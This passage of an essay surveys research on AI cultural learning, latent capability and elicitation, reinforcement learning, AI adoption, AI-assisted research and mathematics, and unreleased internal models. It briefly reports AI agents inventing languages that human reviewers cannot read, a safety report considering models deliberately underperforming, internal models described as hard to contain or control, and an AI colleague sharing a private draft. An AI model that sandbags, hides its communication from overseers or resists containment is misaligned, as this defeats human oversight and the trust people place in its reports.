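
Agents that could read earlier texts developed a more elaborate culture, building on those texts in chains that reached an average maximum of 175 links. When agents couldn't read earlier texts, the chains stayed short but the population survived longer, possibly because the agents had less information to deal with.

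Plentiful food didn't help either. Among agents that could remember the last 20 steps, populations lasted 755 steps on average when food was scarce and 419, with more aggression, when it was abundant. The samples were small, and another AI system decided which texts were original and which built on earlier ones. The agents also used a model trained on human writing, so they knew about maps and rules from the start. *TerraLingua* is good evidence that readable records let agents build on earlier work, but it can't show how long a culture would take to develop from nothing.

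In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied groups of three agents that had no memory between turns, only messages and a shared store of text that steadily decayed. The agents still cooperated to maintain the store and developed increasingly complex texts in it.

Weaker learners can also keep using something they couldn't have invented. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and act on them, while the other had the list of treatments, which changed every round. The agents wrote ordinary English when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had only 150 and could discuss their performance between rounds, agents built on three leading models invented compressed languages that people couldn't understand. By a standard measure, their messages became more than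 five times as hard for a program trained on English to predict. Two weaker models never invented such a language, but weaker models could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

This resembles Henrich's account of human culture. It favours faster accumulation because a developer could have a few expensive models make discoveries and many cheap ones apply them. It could also slow human review, since reviewers can't check messages they don't understand.

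Contact alone isn't enough for AI agents to benefit from one another's skills. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, formed no stable society and had no lasting leaders, which it attributes to their lack of a shared memory. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) explains that the agents didn't store what they read there, so each visit was like their first. The site could still change and appear to learn, because the agents kept reading and rewriting the same stream of posts, but individual agents retained almost nothing. Early human groups needed lasting ties to benefit from their neighbours' skills, and AI agents similarly need somewhere to keep what they learn from one another.

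### Whether AI would have enough variety

Henrich's interviewer suggested that AI could be a far better cultural learner than humans, because AIs could copy everything they know, exchange thoughts directly and grow to a population of billions. Henrich saw great potential in this but said he had no strong opinions about it. He pointed out that many inventions began as mistakes in copying and others came from chance meetings. In Silicon Valley, for example, companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force human societies to try new things. Henrich worried that a very uniform system of AIs would have too few of these accidents and shocks. He was more interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, partly because people have things they care about and want to invent.

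Some experiments support the worry about sameness. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed long conversations between language models. The models kept using new words, but the range of meanings generally stopped growing after the early stages, and human writing on the same topics was more varied. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), AI agents did better than people on a creative task at first, but their answers became less varied over time.

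The same effect could slow down human culture. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) added AI to Henrich's model of how people learn skills. In their model, AI makes people's copies of a skill more accurate but also more alike. In the main comparison, people who use AI for advice make 20 percent smaller errors on average, and their results vary 5 percent less. For people who let AI do most of the work, average error and variation both fall by half. This second group is ahead at first, but the group that uses AI for advice overtakes it after 18 generations.

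Henrich's equation shows why. Suppose 10,000 learners can all copy the best person, and the skill is as hard as the harder one in the Tasmanian example. The table gives the long-run change in skill per generation.

| Use of AI | Loss through poor copying | Gain from variety | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 9.8 | +1.8 |
| For advice | 6.4 | 9.3 | +2.9 |
| For most of the work | 4.0 | 4.9 | +0.9 |

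Heavy use of AI halves the rate of progress, but using it for advice makes progress faster than having no AI. The case for a cultural slowdown therefore depends on how people use AI, and on percentages that Zhong and colleagues chose as an illustration. Eighteen generations of learners could also take decades, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

One conflict in the model could also affect AI agents. Heavy use gives each person better results immediately, so it spreads to everyone, even though the group then progresses more slowly. Light use can survive if groups stay fairly separate and the more successful ones spread. Henrich likewise suggested keeping many different versions of an AI organisation instead of exactly copying one successful version. Developers could do this more easily than any human society, since they can copy whole groups of agents, but they would have to keep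 devoting computing power to versions that look worse at first.

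## Has latent ability in AI been released suddenly so far?

The simplest test for an overhang is to give a trained AI model better prompts or tools without changing its weights. Researchers have run many versions of this test and have often found large gains from elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has.

### Better prompts and tools

Tom Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected results for techniques that developers apply after the main training. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into training compute, the computing power that developers spend on training:

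compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ compute used to train the model

Toolformer, for example, was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute.

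| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Letting the model use a web browser | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01 percent | unchanged |
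| Having a trained checker choose among 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05 percent | 200 times higher |
| Training further on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10 percent | unchanged |

The first two techniques are the best evidence of latent ability because they leave the weights unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning adds no information about the problem, so the model must already have been able to solve it when given room to reason. By contrast, a browser gives a model information it lacked, and further training on scientific text may just teach it more science.

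These gains are large when measured in compute but modest when measured in years of progress. If developers use four times as much training compute every year, a ninefold gain is worth about 1.6 years of progress and a 26-fold gain about 2.4 years. AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years to count it as even a moderate discontinuity. Most of the techniques also helped with only some kinds of task. The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments. They have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall picture.

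If a technique improves every model as much as a ninefold increase in compute would, it raises ability once without changing the rate of progress. However, step-by-step prompting typically helped larger models more, and several techniques did nothing for models below a certain size. If a technique's equivalent increase in compute kept growing with each new model, it would also speed up progress. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains change with scale and how far they add up when developers combine techniques. Their evidence supports a series of one-time gains in ability, while a faster rate of progress is possible but unproven.

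Hidden abilities also matter for safety testing, because a model that seems harmless today may become dangerous when someone finds a better prompt. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which precautions start before a model reaches a dangerous level. Developers now look for such abilities themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers elicitation as part of its risk assessment, and also considers whether a model might deliberately underperform.

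### Reinforcement learning

Developers later used reinforcement learning to greatly improve models' performance in mathematics and programming. A model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the base model, meaning the model before this training, could already solve the problems occasionally, training released a latent ability; otherwise, it created a new one.

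Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

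Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting images. Most of the base models were from the Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

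Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of different problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90 percent on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. The average score on a first attempt rises from 2 to 54 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will probably solve all ten, while the trained model can solve at most six. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training, as success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

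Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest questions it got right in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one attempt used correct reasoning. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model let it solve problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts the researchers tried.

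Yue and colleagues also measured how much latent ability remained. They subtracted the trained model's success rate on one attempt from the base model's success rate when allowed 256 attempts. The gap stayed above 40 percentage points for all six training methods they compared. This comes close to a direct measure of capability overhang, but using this ability requires some way of telling which of the 256 attempts is right. The size of the gap also depends on how many attempts we allow. Someone typing at random would eventually produce Kulveit's 128-bit spell without ever having known it. Yue and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that 128 or even 1,024 attempts are feasible.

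Other researchers soon found evidence on both sides. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supported the idea of latent ability most directly. It describes a way of choosing answers to which the base model assigns a high overall probability, without further training or outside feedback. With this method, the base model did about as well on a single answer as a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills but seldom enabled models to combine them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

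By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives too much credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. It proposes checking the reasoning as well and concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how models solved a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle puzzles with more numbers than those in training and combine operations in new arrangements. They learned balanced arrangements, such as (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), before deeply nested ones, such as 3 + (5 × (2 + 4)).

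The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't tell whether a behaviour was absent from the base model, present but rare, or already in its training data. Several groups have therefore used artificial tasks and controlled what the model learned beforehand.

In one such study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning extended what models could do in 128 attempts only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar limit for problems made by chaining several calculations. Models that had already seen some two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had seen none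 did not improve, although they could do each calculation separately.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation based on tests with three small models. Reinforcement learning can only reward a complete solution if the model sometimes produces one. If it never does, mastering all the separate steps may not help, but a modest amount of training on combined problems can be enough to get reinforcement learning started. Qu concludes that determining whether reinforcement learning creates or amplifies abilities requires first knowing the state of the base model.

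Both descriptions can also be true of the same training run. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 10 percent of the time. It will solve a three-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a six-step problem about once in a million. If practice on three-step problems raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it will solve 73 percent of those problems on the first attempt, and 53 percent of the six-step ones. Each round of practice amplifies something the model could already do, but after several rounds the model may solve problems that it had no practical chance of solving at the start. This looks more like building up an ability over time than releasing one that was already complete.

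Results from 2026 fit that account. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest of four models reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest reached 78 percent, compared with 58. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found both effects. In one experiment, a small model learned to solve 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but its base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the paper attributes partly to a modest improvement in reasoning.

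Short reinforcement learning therefore mostly produces a level change, up to a limit that the base model sets. Longer training on increasingly difficult problems could keep producing gains, but these experiments don't show for how long. They mostly used small models and tasks with clear answers. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, went beyond mathematics and programming and found that elicitation alone recovered some abilities poorly, such as making decisions under uncertainty.

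### Use by people and companies

A model's abilities can also go unused because people don't know about them or can't fit them into their work. In January 2026, OpenAI tried to measure this by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working out an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, someone at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries used three times as many per person as users in the lagging ones.

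Some unused features were ordinary. Among people who used the company's enterprise product at least monthly, 19 percent had never tried data analysis and 12 percent had never used search. Wealth did not fully explain the differences between countries, since Vietnam and Pakistan were among the heaviest users of tools that let AI act on its own. But subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen, because a $20 subscription is a larger share of their income.

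heise online, which called OpenAI's warning partly advertising, adds that the figures don't show that heavier use makes people or countries more productive. Someone who has never used data analysis may have no data to analyse, and people in a country that seems to lag may be using another company's models. A reasoning token is also a measure of the model's effort, so a sevenfold difference in tokens could mean much less than a sevenfold difference in useful work. Since the comparison covers different users at about the same time, it can't tell us whether the gap is closing or how suddenly it might close.

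In *The Overhang*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) judged that, as of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance, but that people barely used these abilities. He asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. Without being told how, it operated Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, and delivered an animated film with voices and music 45 minutes later. Mollick had not known that it could use Blender.

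This is a capability overhang in the sense Clark had in mind for GPT-4. But GPT-6 Astra was new, so its ability had gone unnoticed for only a short time. Mollick also chose the project, knew the book and could recognise what was wrong with the first version. He thinks people with expert knowledge get much more out of AI, partly because users often get a useful method from a model only if they ask for it. If he is right, each user has to find part of the missing input separately, which makes a sudden release across the whole economy less likely.

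Discoveries can spread faster when one user's method works for everyone. A newspaper column quoted in Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a way to get finished programs from it without human intervention. Others could copy the method without rediscovering it.

Companies have more trouble. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports hearing from executives in several industries that, in almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year. The companies as a whole had no comparable boom, and the small teams caused conflict with legal, marketing and engineering departments. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are plausible, because if approvals and coordination take up half of a project's time, speeding up everything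 else can't double its pace.

Mollick blames part of the problem on the design of AI products, which mostly serve one person at a time. A company that gives AI to 10,000 employees gets 10,000 private accounts with no way to work together. Models are also poor at following the unwritten rules of an office. He describes a Google study that placed an AI colleague in more than 20 teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked about a poster, it shared an unfinished draft that the owner wanted to keep private. It also bothered senior staff with minor problems.

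In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will transform society, but still only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Two of them developed this view in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think the delays could be shortened. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will hold up their use, but governments could look for quicker ways to test drugs. Such a reform could release a good deal of existing ability at once within one field.

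Better use of existing AI models would bring a one-time increase in their benefit. Suppose the useful ability of AI doubles every year and firms use it only as well as they could have used the models of three years ago. They then get one eighth of what current models offer. If they cut the delay to one year, they would get half, so the benefit would grow an extra fourfold while they caught up, then go back to doubling every year. The evidence so far suggests that this catch-up is happening gradually and unevenly. It could lead to a lasting rise in the growth rate only if the additional output helped people improve AI itself.

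### Research on AI by AI

A lasting speedup in progress would be most likely to start at AI companies. They have the strongest reason to use their own models well, and improvements in AI research could help them build better models.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

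The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this involves AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links the process to faster launches.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose each new improvement takes 30 percent more work than the last, and AI lets the staff do 30 percent more work in the same time. Progress would stay on trend, but without AI it would have slowed. Frequent launches are also compatible with steady progress, since a company can release twice as many models that each improve half as much. Something may also have changed between the two statements, but the index is better evidence about the rate of progress than an executive's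 account of what contributed to it.

The figure for code changes helps explain why the effect might be small. If 12 percent of changes took no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff would complete changes only about 1.14 times as fast. AI probably also saves time on the other changes, so the gain in programming should be larger. But researchers also have to decide what to test, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

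Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked results. When the team had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The team describes these results as initial and plans to repeat the test with newer models.

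So far, there is only weak evidence that the rate of AI research has changed. DeepMind's index has been steady, but it covers only one company and might miss the early stages of an acceleration, since a small increase in a growth rate takes time to show.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence against the view that AI has only improved gradually comes from mathematics. Tier 4 contains the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

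A test score exaggerates changes in the middle of its range, so a rise from almost nothing to almost everything in 14 months can look like a sudden release without being one. One way to correct for this is to use odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. The odds rose from about 1:19 to about 41:1. If they had grown by the same percentage every month, the score would have been 18 percent after three months, 48 percent after six, 79 percent after nine and 94 percent after twelve. Anyone who checked the score only occasionally would have mistaken this steady growth for a breakthrough. Two scores aren't enough to show that growth was steady, and the revision of the test makes them less comparable.

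Before GPT-6 Astra's result, AI models had solved all but one problem in the tier at least once. Much of the final rise must therefore have come from one model reliably solving problems that different models had already solved in some attempt. This resembles the difference between pass@k and first-attempt success, except that the attempts came from several models rather than one base model.

Famous open problems offer a different test, because nobody could have included their solutions in the training data. Mollick reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Weeks earlier, betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician had expected it no earlier than 2050. The forecasts were wrong by about 9 and 24 years, but AI's ability need not have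 jumped by the same amount. Because a proof either works or it doesn't, a model can get steadily better at mathematics for years before proving the hypothesis, much as aeroplanes improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic.

Matrix multiplication has a longer record for comparison. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower the exponent. Volker Strassen reduced it to 2.81 in 1969, and by 1990 it had fallen to 2.376. Over the next 34 years it fell only to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

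Measured in years of earlier progress, this jump's size depends almost entirely on which trend we use. It equals about 15 years at the average rate between 1969 and 2024, but more than 800 years at the rate between 1990 and 2024. The jump was a one-time change in level, with no new growth rate to measure, because the exponent can't fall any further. It was also a jump in what people knew about matrices, which doesn't by itself imply an equally large jump in the ability of the AI that produced that knowledge.

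These results could have come from latent ability, but new training or steady growth that crossed a threshold fits them better. GPT-6 Astra was a new model, and developers have an unusually good way to train for mathematics, because a system that can check its own answers can keep learning from them. If a general latent ability had been released, we might have expected similar progress on open-ended research, but Kapoor and colleagues found much less. Better tools and more computing time may still have released some latent ability. Measuring how much would require giving the best models of July 2025 the same tools and computing time that the best models of autumn 2026 had.

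Some results may instead have drawn on a culture overhang. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result. The proof could be so short because most of its ingredients were already in the literature and nobody had put them together. But a short proof could also contain an entirely new idea, so its length is only weak evidence.

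### Models that companies have not released

An internal model found that proof. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests, according to Axios (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Many employees at both companies no longer believe that the strongest of these models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

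From the public's point of view, this is a clear example of latent capacity, which is released when a company decides to publish its models. If a company's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones, publishing them would give users six months of progress in a day. After this one-time jump, public models would improve at about the same rate as before. The release could change that rate only if outside researchers used the models to speed up AI research more than the company already was.

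Access can also disappear suddenly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for every customer, although the models' abilities had not changed.

Companies can use these models for research while keeping them from the public, so the models' abilities are not going unused as the mental capacity of early humans did. A long delay before release could therefore make the eventual jump for users larger without slowing progress inside the company.
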